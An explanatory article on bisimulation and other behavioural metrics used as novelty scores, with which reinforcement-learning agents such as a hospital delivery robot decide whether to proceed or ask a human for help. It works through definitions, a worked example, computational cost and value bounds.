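# Behavioural and bisimulation metrics as measures of state novelty

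## Why does it matter how the distance to a familiar state is measured?

Behavioural metrics measure how far apart two situations are for an agent by what they mean for action rather than by how they look. Two situations may count as close because they lead to the same rewards, because they call for the same actions, or because the agent can get from one to the other in a few steps. Bisimulation metrics, one family of these, compare two situations' rewards and then, recursively, the situations that each action leads to. An agent can use such a distance to judge whether its present situation resembles any it knows, and so whether to go ahead, take care or call a person.

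That judgement matters because learned controllers often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that good driving after a crash does not undo it.

### States, rewards and the novelty score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. It then moves to a new state drawn from a distribution $P(s,a)$ that depends only on the current state and action. For a hospital delivery robot, the state might include its position, its battery charge and where nearby people are. Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from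 now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function gives the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows the rule from there. Writing $R_k$ for the reward that arrives $k$ steps after the start:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \mid \text{start in } s\right]$$

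The robot usually receives an observation, such as a camera image, rather than the state itself. A neural network called the encoder turns that observation into a vector, and distances between vectors are used in place of distances between states.

To judge familiarity the agent also needs a reference set $D$, the stored states it treats as known, and a distance $d$. The novelty score of a state is its distance to the nearest member of the set:

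$$\text{novelty}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in D} d(s, \hat{s})$$

Some methods use the nearest few members instead of one, and some store pairs of states and actions. Most of the distances relevant here are pseudometrics. A pseudometric is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality and gives every state distance zero from itself, but it may also give distance zero to two different states. This is useful because two corridors that differ only in their wallpaper can then count as the same place.

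How novel a state appears depends on the choice of distance $d$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (Dadashi, Rezaeifar et al., 2021) gives the example of a maze, where two spots on either side of a wall can be centimetres apart on the plan but a long walk apart for the agent.

### One number, opposite responses

The score was first used as a threshold. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014) describes an agent that asks for a demonstration when the Euclidean distance from its state to the nearest state a teacher has demonstrated is more than three times the average nearest-neighbour distance within the demonstrations. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses a similar cut-off to separate known states from unknown ones, where the agent has no stored action to fall back on.

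Robots still use distance to detect unfamiliar states. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robot arm that swerves to avoid people can end up in positions its training never covered. The controller measures the squared distance from the current encoded image to the nearest encoded image from an expert. When that distance passes a threshold, the controller steers towards actions that should bring the arm back to familiar positions. The retail humanoid in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) fits a set of Gaussian clusters to the encoded training states and reports the distance to the nearest cluster. The robot in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead hands control to a human based partly on how much several copies of its policy disagree.

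Plaut and colleagues supply a theory for the version that asks for help, or defers. They assume local generalization, meaning that if a human mentor took some action in state $s'$, then copying that action in state $s$ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\|s - s'\|$, for some constant $L$. Their agent chooses an action, finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if that state is more than $\varepsilon$ away. A smaller $\varepsilon$ limits the harm from each mistake, which is at most $L\varepsilon$, but it also means more questions. The agent has to cover the state space with balls of radius $\varepsilon$, and the number of balls grows like $1/\varepsilon^n$ in $n$ dimensions.

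With the chosen threshold, the bound on requests for help over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Each irrelevant dimension in the encoding increases $n$ and so raises the bound. Leaving out constants and other factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests when $n$ is 1 and about 530,000 when $n$ is 10.

The agent in this theory does not need to know $L$ or the encoding. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, stress that a suitable encoding only has to exist. But the agent does need correct nearest-neighbour distances in that encoding, so whoever supplies the distance must solve the hard part of the problem. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper, where they liken the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem.

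Offline reinforcement learning uses the score as a penalty. The agent learns from a fixed log of past experience and cannot try new actions. A neural network can greatly overestimate the value of actions that never appear in the log, and a policy that maximises value will choose those actions. Dadashi and colleagues therefore add a term to the learning objective that decreases with distance from the logged data, which keeps the policy close to that data.

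Exploration methods reward distance from familiar states instead of penalising it. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives its ordinary reward plus a multiple of its distance from the nearest state it has visited in the current episode, so it heads for states far from those it has already visited.

The harm done by a bad distance depends on how it is used. If the score is high when nothing that matters has changed (a false alarm), the deferring agent wastes its supervisor's time, the offline policy avoids good actions, and the explorer wastes its own time on something worthless. If the score is low when the state contains a new danger (a missed hazard), the deferring agent carries on alone, the offline policy relies on a value that no data supports, and the explorer merely fails to investigate. Good results as an exploration bonus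 therefore do not show that a distance is suitable for deciding when to call for help.

### How a generic distance goes wrong

A generic distance compares raw observations, or neural features that were not built from rewards, actions or dynamics. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents driven only by curiosity in 54 simulated environments and named three properties that a good feature space needs. It should be compact (leaving out what is irrelevant), sufficient (keeping everything important) and stable (not changing while the agent learns). Raw pixels are sufficient and stable but far from compact, and agents that used them performed poorly in all the environments.

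In the famous noisy-TV example, Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for encountering things it could not predict and put it in a maze with a television it could control. Such an agent can keep collecting reward from the television without making progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a screen that flickers by itself from one that the agent triggers. *CIG* (2026) builds tests of the second kind, in which the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears.

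A distance to memory can have the same problem. If a screen of random static fills a tenth of a colour image of 160 by 120 pixels, it covers 5,760 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Two images of the same corridor then differ by about 960 in squared distance. Storing more images barely helps, because the squared distance varies by only about 15 either way. The nearest of several thousand stored frames is still near 900, a distance of 30. A box on the floor that covers ten by ten pixels and shifts each of its 300 numbers by 0.5 adds 75 to the squared distance, which raises the novelty score from about 30 to about 31. Under the 2014 rule of three times the average, the threshold would be near 90, so the robot would fail to detect the box and drive into it.

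Even a small amount of noise can make an exploration method fail. Jiang and colleagues added Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 to the input of agents in a grid world where the agents must find a key and open a door. NovelD, a strong exploration method that had done well there without the noise, failed completely. It gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state within an episode, and with noisy input it counts every visit as the first.

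The box also shows the opposite fault, where a decisive change alters few pixels. Plaut and colleagues give a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as one smooth dimension would put a safe case very close to a dangerous one.

Measuring distance between encoded vectors instead of pixels can make this fault worse, through feature collapse. Training pushes an encoder to keep the information its task needs, but not to separate inputs that the task doesn't require it to distinguish, so it can map a foreign input to the same place as familiar ones. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested whether image classifiers trained on photographs of ten kinds of object would be more uncertain about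 pictures of house numbers. They measured the probability that a model is more uncertain about a random foreign image than about a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. One model with an unconstrained encoder scored 0.498, although it classified the familiar photographs with 93.6% accuracy. A model whose encoder was constrained so that distances between encoded vectors could not shrink or stretch too far relative to distances between inputs scored 0.959. The two encoders also differed in architecture, and a second unconstrained model scored 0.876, so the severity of collapse varies.

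The constraint ties distances between features to distances between inputs. This is a problem when an agent has a flickering screen in view, because the static is part of the input and so can affect the distances between features.

A large pretrained encoder does not settle the question either. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) tested essentially the same novelty score on narrow image collections, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. They counted how many familiar images a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the foreign ones. The table gives averages over ten collections for an encoder fine-tuned on the narrow collection and for one pretrained on varied images with no fine-tuning.

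| Encoder behind the nearest-neighbour score | False alarms, foreign images from another domain | False alarms, unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the narrow collection | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Pretrained on varied images, left frozen | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The frozen encoder is very good at detecting a change from satellite photographs to handwritten digits, but poor at detecting that a river is new when the reference set contains only houses and factories. These are classifiers rather than agents, but most new hazards for a robot will be like the river, an unfamiliar thing in a familiar place.

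### Unfamiliar, or only different from a moment ago

Exploration papers also use "novelty" for the distance between one state and the next, which does not measure familiarity. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) gives the formula for one such method, RIDE, which rewards the agent in proportion to $\|\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\|$, where $\phi$ is the encoder. If an agent paces between a red room and a blue room, this distance is large at every crossing, even after the agent has seen both rooms and its distance to memory is zero. RIDE needs a separate visit count to discourage the pacing.

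Hou and colleagues class both kinds as episodic bonuses and report results for one of each. They gave agents in a simple car-on-a-hill task an extra action that replaced the true observation with random numbers. The share of the state space that the agents covered fell from 89% to 32% for EME, which uses consecutive states, and from 82% to 54% for the memory-based method of Jiang and colleagues. The two methods also use different distances, so these results don't isolate the effect of using memory rather than consecutive states.

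Even a distance to remembered states can measure the wrong thing if the agent stores every state it passes through. The previous state is then always in the reference set, so the novelty score can never exceed the length of the last step. An agent moving onto thin ice in small steps would find each position close to the one before and never flag the danger. When novelty is used to decide when to defer, the reference set therefore has to consist of states that somebody has vouched for. Plaut and colleagues' agent adds a state only if it was unfamiliar enough to ask about and the mentor answered.

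The best set of past states to compare a new state with depends on how similar the episodes are. Henaff and colleagues compared exploration bonuses based on an agent's whole history with bonuses based on the current episode alone. When every episode used the same map of connected rooms, the average reward was 0.99 with the whole-history bonus and 0.83 with the episodic one. When each episode had a new map, the average was 0.00 with the whole-history bonus and 0.87 with the episodic one.

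None of this fixes what $d$ itself should compare. Researchers have tried several answers that start from control instead of appearance:

- Bisimulation metrics compare the rewards that two states lead to, under whichever action separates them most.
- On-policy bisimulation metrics and the MICo distance compare the rewards that two states lead to under one particular policy.
- The policy similarity metric compares the actions that a good policy takes from each state, now and later.
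- Temporal distances compare states by the number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other.
- Distances over controllable features compare only the parts of each state that the agent's own actions can change.

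## What is a bisimulation metric and how is it computed?

Computer scientists devised bisimulation as a yes-or-no check of whether two processes behave alike, meaning that no test could tell them apart. Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to Markov decision processes in 2003 to shrink large problems. If several states behave identically, a planner can merge them into one and solve the smaller problem.

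### Exact bisimulation

Suppose someone sorts all the states into groups. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group meet two conditions for every action $a$:

- The action earns the same reward in both states, so $r(s,a) = r(t,a)$.
- The action leads to each group $C$ with the same probability from both states, so $P(s,a)(C) = P(t,a)(C)$.

The next states may differ, as long as they fall into the same groups in the same proportions. Many sortings are valid, including the useless one that puts every state in its own group. Two states are bisimilar if at least one valid sorting puts them in the same group.

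To find the coarsest valid sorting, an algorithm starts with all states in one group and splits it wherever rewards differ. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of reaching some group, and repeats this until nothing more splits. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an early algorithm for this task. The number of operations in the 2003 version grows like $|A||S|^3$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states.

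*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives the example of a grid world with an exact copy of itself stacked on top. At every move the agent has a 50% chance of jumping to the other level. The second level doubles the number of states, but each cell is bisimilar to its copy, so an agent that had seen only the lower level would be right to treat the upper one as familiar.

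The test is problematic because it is all or nothing. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) illustrate this in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* with a few states and a single action, which can lead to a state $v$. If $v$ has zero reward, all the states are bisimilar. If its reward is even slightly positive, two of the other states are bisimilar only if their probabilities of reaching $v$ are exactly equal. Probabilities that an agent estimates from data are practically never exactly equal, so almost every state would count as new under this test.

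### The metric

Ferns and colleagues replaced the test with a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and that grows gradually as their rewards and transitions drift apart. In the form that Castro uses, it is the distance $d$ that satisfies the following equation for every pair of states:

$$d(s,t) = \max_{a}\Big(|r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_1(d)\big(P(s,a), P(t,a)\big)\Big)$$

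The first term is the difference in immediate reward when the agent takes the same action in both states. The second term is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the two distributions of next states, scaled down by the discount factor $\gamma$. The maximum selects the action for which the two states differ most.

The Wasserstein distance treats probability as freight. To turn a distribution $P$ into a distribution $Q$, someone has to ship probability from the states where $P$ has too much to the states where it has too little. Shipping one unit from state $i$ to state $j$ costs $d(i,j)$, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

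$$W_1(d)(P,Q) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \lambda_{ij}\, d(i,j) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j \lambda_{ij} = P(i),\quad \sum_i \lambda_{ij} = Q(j)$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the amount of probability moved from state $i$ to state $j$. Each amount is weighted by the bisimulation distance between $i$ and $j$, which makes the definition recursive. Two states are close if every action gives about the same reward in both and leads to states that are also close. When transitions are deterministic, $W_1$ is the distance between the two next states.

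A simpler way to compare distributions is to ignore the distances between states and add up the differences in probability. Ferns and colleagues tried a version of this on a grid of 25 cells, comparing the probabilities of reaching each group of bisimilar states. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But when they merged all states within a chosen distance of each other, at high discount factors the result jumped from no states merged to all states merged as that distance increased. Such a distance can hardly grade how unfamiliar a state is, because it treats a move to a slightly different place like a move to a completely different one.

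### A worked example

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot knows one state, K. Moving forward from K earns 0 and leads to a state P, where any action earns 1 and ends the episode. Sidestepping from K earns 0 and ends the episode. After the episode ends, every reward is 0. The robot now meets five new states, each differing from K in one way.

The algorithm for computing the distances starts by setting them all to zero. It then puts those zeros into the right-hand side of the equation and uses the results as the next estimate.

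| New state | How it differs from K | Distance from K after round 1 | Distance from K after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | There is a new poster on the wall | 0 | 0 |
| B | Forward leads to Q, which pays 0.5 instead of 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | Moving forward breaks a vase, at no cost in reward | 0 | 0 |
| D | Sidestepping costs 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | Forward leads to P with probability 0.8 and to Q with probability 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 |

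Round 1 compares only immediate rewards. Sidestepping earns a reward of 0 in K and −1 in D, so D is already at distance 1 from K. This round also puts P and Q 0.5 apart. Round 2 carries that difference back to the states that lead to P and Q. Moving forward takes the robot from K to P but from B to Q, so B is at distance 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from K. For E, the optimal transport plan leaves 0.8 of the probability in place and moves 0.2 from P to Q, a distance of 0.5. This gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 0.09 after discounting. A third round changes nothing, because every episode ends within two steps.

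A robot that asks for help when the distance exceeds 0.1 would carry on in A, C and E and ask in B and D. The poster no longer causes a false alarm. Breaking the vase also adds nothing to the distance, because the state after the breakage gives exactly the same reward as P.

Moving forward is the best action in both K and D and is worth 0.9 in both, so a robot that acts well would never incur the penalty. D is still the farthest state because the metric takes the maximum over all actions, including bad ones. Castro calls the metric pessimistic for this reason, but grants that pessimism is desirable when the aim is to guarantee safe behaviour. Castro proposes an on-policy version that leaves out actions the agent's policy never takes.

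### Why the equation has exactly one solution

The equation defines a distance in terms of itself, but it has exactly one solution. If two candidate distances differ by at most $\delta$ on every pair of states, then the average distance a transport plan moves probability also differs by at most $\delta$ between them, because the plan moves one unit of probability in total. The Wasserstein terms on the right-hand side therefore differ by at most $\delta$, and by at most $\gamma\delta$ after discounting. The reward terms are identical, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the difference, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma\delta$.

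Each round therefore shrinks the largest disagreement to at most $\gamma$ times its former size. The equation has at most one solution, because a round leaves every solution unchanged and so could not shrink the disagreement between two different ones. The Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists and that repeated rounds approach it from any starting point. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes this argument. Ferns and colleagues originally argued instead that estimates starting from zero can only rise, and that they rise to the smallest distance that solves the equation.

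The uniqueness argument requires discounting. If every action in two states gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is, the distance between the states must satisfy $d = \gamma d$. The only solution is $d = 0$ when $\gamma < 1$, but any value of $d$ is a solution when $\gamma = 1$.

The discount factor also affects how many rounds the calculation needs. If the distances are scaled so that none exceeds 1, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $\gamma^n$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 44 rounds when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99.

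Papers weight the two terms of the equation differently, so a threshold chosen for one paper's metric may be wrong for another's. Castro gives the reward difference a weight of 1 and the next-state difference a weight of $\gamma$. Ferns and colleagues allow any two weights that sum to at most 1 and suggest $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. With those suggested weights, every distance in the example is a tenth as large, so B's distance falls to 0.045 and the robot with a threshold of 0.1 no longer asks about it.

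The weight on next states can change which state is nearer, because it sets how much differences further in the future count. Suppose sidestepping in D carried a penalty of 0.4 instead of 1, and keep the weight on rewards at 1. D would then be nearer to K than B is if the weight on next states were 0.9 (0.4 against 0.45), but farther if it were 0.5 (0.4 against 0.25).

### What it costs to compute

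Each round requires solving a separate shipping problem for every action and pair of states. Ferns and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of $|A||S|^4 \log|S|$ operations per round. With the same number of actions, going from the 25 cells of their test grid to 1,000 states multiplies the work by more than five million. The calculation also needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

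Ferns and colleagues extended the definition to infinitely many states, including continuous ones, in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*. Computing the distances in large or continuous problems remained difficult.

On-the-fly methods save work by skipping most pairs of states in each round. In the version by Comanici, Panangaden and Precup (2012), as Castro describes it, the algorithm splits the states into sets and updates the sets at different intervals, but it still needs a complete list of the states.

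Castro's own method works from experience instead, for problems where each action has a single certain outcome. It starts with all distances at zero and repeatedly draws two recorded transitions that used the same action, one from $s$ to $s'$ and one from $t$ to $t'$. It then raises the estimate for $s$ and $t$ if the new evidence calls for a larger one:

$$d(s,t) \leftarrow \max\Big(d(s,t),\; |r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, d(s',t')\Big)$$

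Castro proves that the estimates converge to the true metric if every pair of states has some chance of being sampled with every action. Until they converge, the estimates can only be too low. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for an agent that asks for help, because they make a state look more familiar than it is. In the worked example, D stays at distance 0 from K until the data include someone sidestepping in D and incurring the charge.

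The restriction to deterministic outcomes also matters, because the same update would overestimate the distance for E. The first recorded slip to Q would raise the estimate to 0.45, five times the true distance of 0.09, and the maximum would then keep it there.

Castro also trained a neural network to output the distance directly from descriptions of two states, so no list is needed. Castro checked the network against exact distances in a grid world of 31 cells. It learned about as well when random noise was added to each cell's coordinates, which made the problem continuous. However, the output of such a network is not guaranteed to be symmetric or to obey the triangle inequality. Castro also stopped training after 2,500 steps because taking the maximum tends to make the network overestimate distances.

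*Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) deals with random outcomes, but without any choice of action. Suppose two robots always move forward, one starting in K and the other in E. Their random transitions may be correlated in any way, provided that each robot taken alone still follows its own transition probabilities and that neither robot's transitions depend on the other's future. The distance is the smallest total difference in discounted reward that any such correlation can achieve on average. For K and E, the best correlation sends both robots to P 80% of the time. In the other 20%, their rewards differ by 0.5 one step later, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09, the same as before.

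Calo and colleagues proved that the two calculations always agree, up to the choice of weights. They then expressed the search for the best correlation as a single finite linear program. Their algorithm solves it approximately and reuses the shipping plans from each round in the next, while other methods start over every round. On randomly generated problems, it ran up to ten times faster than two of those methods.

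The work per round still grows like $n^4$ for $n$ states, so a tenfold speedup allows less than twice as many states. In sparse problems, where every state has at most $k$ possible successors, the work falls to about $n^2k^2$. For 1,000 states with ten successors each, that is 10,000 times less. The method requires known transition probabilities, and because it compares processes without actions, it does not compute the maximum over actions that distinguishes D.

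### When the same action has a different name

The bisimulation metric compares each action with the same action in the other state, "forward" with "forward" and "sidestep" with "sidestep". Suppose the example also had a state M where the effects of the two actions were swapped, so that sidestepping led to P and moving forward ended the episode. The robot could reach the same outcomes from M as from K, but the distance between M and K would be 0.9, nearly as large as the distance between D and K.

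Taylor, Precup and Panangaden addressed this in 2009 with lax bisimulation, which lets each action in one state match any action in the other. As Castro sets it out, the first step is to measure the distance between two state-action pairs:

$$\delta\big((s,a),(t,b)\big) = |r(s,a) - r(t,b)| + \gamma\, W_1(d)\big(P(s,a), P(t,b)\big)$$

Each action in $s$ then takes its best match in $t$, each action in $t$ takes its best match in $s$, and the worst of all these matches is the distance between the states:

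$$d_{\text{lax}}(s,t) = \max\Big(\max_a \min_b \delta\big((s,a),(t,b)\big),\; \max_b \min_a \delta\big((s,a),(t,b)\big)\Big)$$

The lax distance from K to M is 0. A lax distance is never larger than the ordinary distance, but it is still pessimistic. D remains at distance 1 from K because no action in K resembles one that carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode.

Whether relabelling is safe depends on how the agent uses the match. The agent in Plaut et al. copies the action a mentor took in the nearest stored state. In M, copying "forward" from K would earn nothing, so a lax distance of 0 would wrongly lead that agent to go ahead. An agent that uses lax distances also has to carry over which actions match.

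### The 2025 revision

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, also compare state-action pairs, but they average over the actions that a policy $\pi$ takes instead of looking for the best match. Their distance $U$ satisfies

$$U(s,t) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s),\, b \sim \pi(t)}\Big[|r(s,a) - r(t,b)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[U(s',t')]\Big]$$

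where $s'$ and $t'$ are independent draws of the next states. The target of their criticism is the on-policy metric, not the 2004 original. The on-policy metric averages each state's rewards first and compares the averages afterwards, which can hide a difference.

Their example has three states, here called X, Y and Z. In X, the policy chooses with equal probability between waiting, which gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing, and pressing a left button, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to Z. Y is the same, but with a right button. In Z, the agent can only wait, and each step gives a reward of 0.5. From any of the three states, the average reward is 0.5 at every step, so the on-policy metric puts all three at distance zero from each other.

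Zhang and colleagues object to the zero distance between X and Y because the policy presses different buttons in the two states. That zero is defensible, since the states differ only in the name of a button and lax bisimulation also gives 0. The zero distance between X and Z is harder to accept, because a gamble between 0 and 1 is not the same as a steady 0.5. The 2004 metric puts X and Z at least 0.5 apart because waiting gives different rewards in the two states.

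The revised distance between X and Y is $4/((2-\gamma)(4-\gamma))$, or about 1.17 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. (The paper prints half that, because its appendix uses a button reward of 0.5 where the set-up has 1.) But the distance from X to itself is also 1.17, because the formula draws the two actions independently, so the agent may wait on one visit to X and press the button on the other. X is even nearer to Z, at 0.91, than to itself. An agent that used this distance as a novelty score could return to X after storing it and rate it as novel as Y.

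The revision has nonetheless helped agents learn. Zhang and colleagues applied it to MICo and SimSR, two methods that train an encoder with on-policy distances, and tested them on nine simulated control tasks with camera images. Both methods were built on the learning algorithm DrQ-v2. The original versions each did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of the nine tasks, but the revised MICo beat it on eight and the revised SimSR on all nine. On one hard reaching task, the average score rose from 307 to 963 for MICo and from 95 to 857 for SimSR, compared with 572 for DrQ-v2 alone. The MICo and SimSR scores are averages of only three runs per task, and the DrQ-v2 scores are averages of six. These scores measure how well the agents performed and don't show whether the distance picks out unfamiliar states.

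The revised methods also learn the relative weight of rewards and next states during training instead of fixing it in advance. In the MICo version, the weight on next states rose from its initial 0.5 on every task before settling. A threshold for asking for help set early in training could therefore be wrong by the end.

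## What does closeness to a known state guarantee?

Write $V^*(s)$ for the optimal value of a state, the most discounted reward that any policy can expect from there. Two states at bisimulation distance $d(s,t)$ have optimal values that differ by at most that distance:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$$

Ferns and colleagues proved this bound for their original metric in 2004. The bound is the main argument for using the metric as a novelty score, since no such inequality links reward to a distance between images. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the bound to states in two separate decision processes, so it also applies when a robot compares a corridor in a new hospital with one in its old hospital.

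### Why the bound holds

The proof runs two calculations side by side. One is value iteration, the standard way to compute $V^*$, which starts from $V_0 = 0$ everywhere and repeats

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}[V_n(s')] \Big)$$

The other is the round-by-round calculation of the metric, which starts from $d_0 = 0$. The claim is that $|V_n(s) - V_n(t)| \le d_n(s,t)$ after every round $n$. At round 0 both sides are zero. If the claim holds for every pair after $n$ rounds, it also holds after the next one:

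1. Two maxima over the same actions differ by no more than the largest difference for any single action. So for some action $a$, the gap between $V_{n+1}(s)$ and $V_{n+1}(t)$ is at most $|r(s,a) - r(t,a)|$ plus $\gamma$ times the gap between the expected values of $V_n$ under $P(s,a)$ and $P(t,a)$.
2. Take the cheapest shipping plan $\lambda$ from $P(s,a)$ to $P(t,a)$, with $d_n$ as the cost. The gap between the two expected values is the size of $\sum_{i,j} \lambda_{ij}\,(V_n(i) - V_n(j))$, because the plan ships exactly the first distribution out and the second one in.
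3. Each difference $V_n(i) - V_n(j)$ is at most $d_n(i,j)$ by assumption, so the sum is at most the cost of the plan, which is the Wasserstein distance.

Adding the reward term gives at most $d_{n+1}(s,t)$. Both calculations converge, so the inequality survives in the limit.

The bound on value differences depends on the metric's weights. If the metric multiplies reward differences by $c_R$ and next-state differences by $c_T$, with $c_T$ at least $\gamma$, the same proof gives $c_R|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$. With the weights that Ferns and colleagues suggest, state B of the running example is 0.045 from K, and dividing by $c_R = 0.1$ again gives a bound of 0.45 on the difference between their optimal values.

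When $c_T$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the metric discounts the future more heavily than the value function does, and the bound needs an extra term. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong derive it for rewards between 0 and 1. They state it for the value of a fixed policy and the on-policy metric $d_\pi$:

$$c_R|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le d_\pi(s,t) + \frac{2c_R(\gamma - c_T)}{(1-\gamma)(1-c_T)}$$

Their argument treats the metric as a valid bound for an agent with discount factor $c_T$, then adds the error from changing the discount factor, once for each state. The same argument applies to $V^*$ and the original metric.

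The extra term greatly weakens the guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $c_T = 0.8$ and $c_R = 1$, it is 10, and no two values can differ by more than 10 anyway. Rewards are never negative here, so the two corrections have the same sign and the factor of 2 can be dropped, but that still leaves 5, half of the whole range. The term is large because a metric with $c_T$ below $\gamma$ gives too little weight to rewards far in the future. A difference of 1 in a reward 20 steps away changes the value by 0.12 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but changes the distance by about a millionth when $c_T$ is 0.5. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong nonetheless got surprisingly strong results from agents trained with $c_T$ below $\gamma$, so an agent can learn well with a metric that guarantees almost nothing about values.

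### From the bound to a decision

Every known state $t$ puts a floor of $V^*(t) - d(s,t)$ under the value of a new state $s$. All these floors are valid at once, so the best pessimistic estimate is the highest of them:

$$\underline{V}(s) = \max_{t \in D}\big(V^*(t) - d(s,t)\big)$$

The nearest known state does not always give the highest lower bound on $V^*(s)$. Each known state's bound is its value minus its distance from $s$, so a state 0.1 away with value 0.2 gives 0.1, while a state 0.5 away with value 0.75 gives 0.25. None of these bounds can exceed $V^*(s)$, which is at most the nearest state's value plus its distance. If an agent uses only the nearest state, its bound is therefore lower than the highest one by at most twice the distance to that state.

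To turn the estimate into a rule for deferral, the agent needs to know what deferring is worth. Say that a person can always take the parcel from the delivery robot and finish the job by hand, and that this is worth $h$ after subtracting the cost of the person's time. The robot should go ahead if $\underline{V}(s) \ge h$, which means that some known state satisfies

$$d(s,t) \le V^*(t) - h$$

So no single distance threshold applies to every known state. Each known state has its own radius within which other states are guaranteed to be worth at least $h$, and this radius is larger for more valuable states. A known state worth less than $h$ provides no such guarantee for any state, including itself.

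K has value 0.9 in the running example. If deferring is worth 0.6, K's radius is 0.3.

| New state | Distance from K | What the bound allows for $V^*$ | True $V^*$ | Robot's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (new poster) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Goes ahead |
| B (forward leads to half the reward) | 0.45 | 0.45 to 1.35 | 0.45 | Defers |
| C (forward breaks a vase) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Goes ahead |
| D (sidestepping costs 1) | 1 | −0.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 | Defers |
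| E (forward sometimes leads to half the reward) | 0.09 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.81 | Goes ahead |
| M (the two actions have swapped effects) | 0.9 | 0 to 1.8 | 0.9 | Defers |

The values of B and E are at the lower ends of their intervals, so no general bound based on this distance could be tighter. Deferring in B is also right, because the state is worth only 0.45. D and M are as valuable as K, and a robot that knew how to act in them would waste someone's time by deferring.

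### The cost of copying the neighbour's action

The optimal value of $s$ is the reward the robot could earn from $s$ if it knew what to do, but in an unfamiliar state it may not know. The obvious choice is the action that is best in the known state $t$.

The proof above compares the two states one action at a time, so it also covers copying $t$'s best action once in $s$. For any given action, the value of taking it and then acting optimally differs by at most $d(s,t)$ between the two states. Copying $t$'s best action and then acting optimally therefore has a value of at least $V^*(t) - d(s,t)$, which is the floor that the deferral rule uses. The optimal value of $s$ is at most $V^*(t) + d(s,t)$, so the robot loses at most $2d(s,t)$ compared with acting optimally from the start.

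Losses close to that limit can occur. For example, suppose going left in a known state gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0.99, while in a new state left gives 0.9 and right gives 1.09. If the next state is the same in all four cases, the two states are 0.1 apart. A robot that copies the best action from the known state, left, gets 0.9 instead of 1.09, a loss of 0.19.

A robot that keeps copying pays again at each step. If its novelty score never exceeds $d$ along the way, the total loss is at most

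$$2d\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{2d}{1-\gamma}$$

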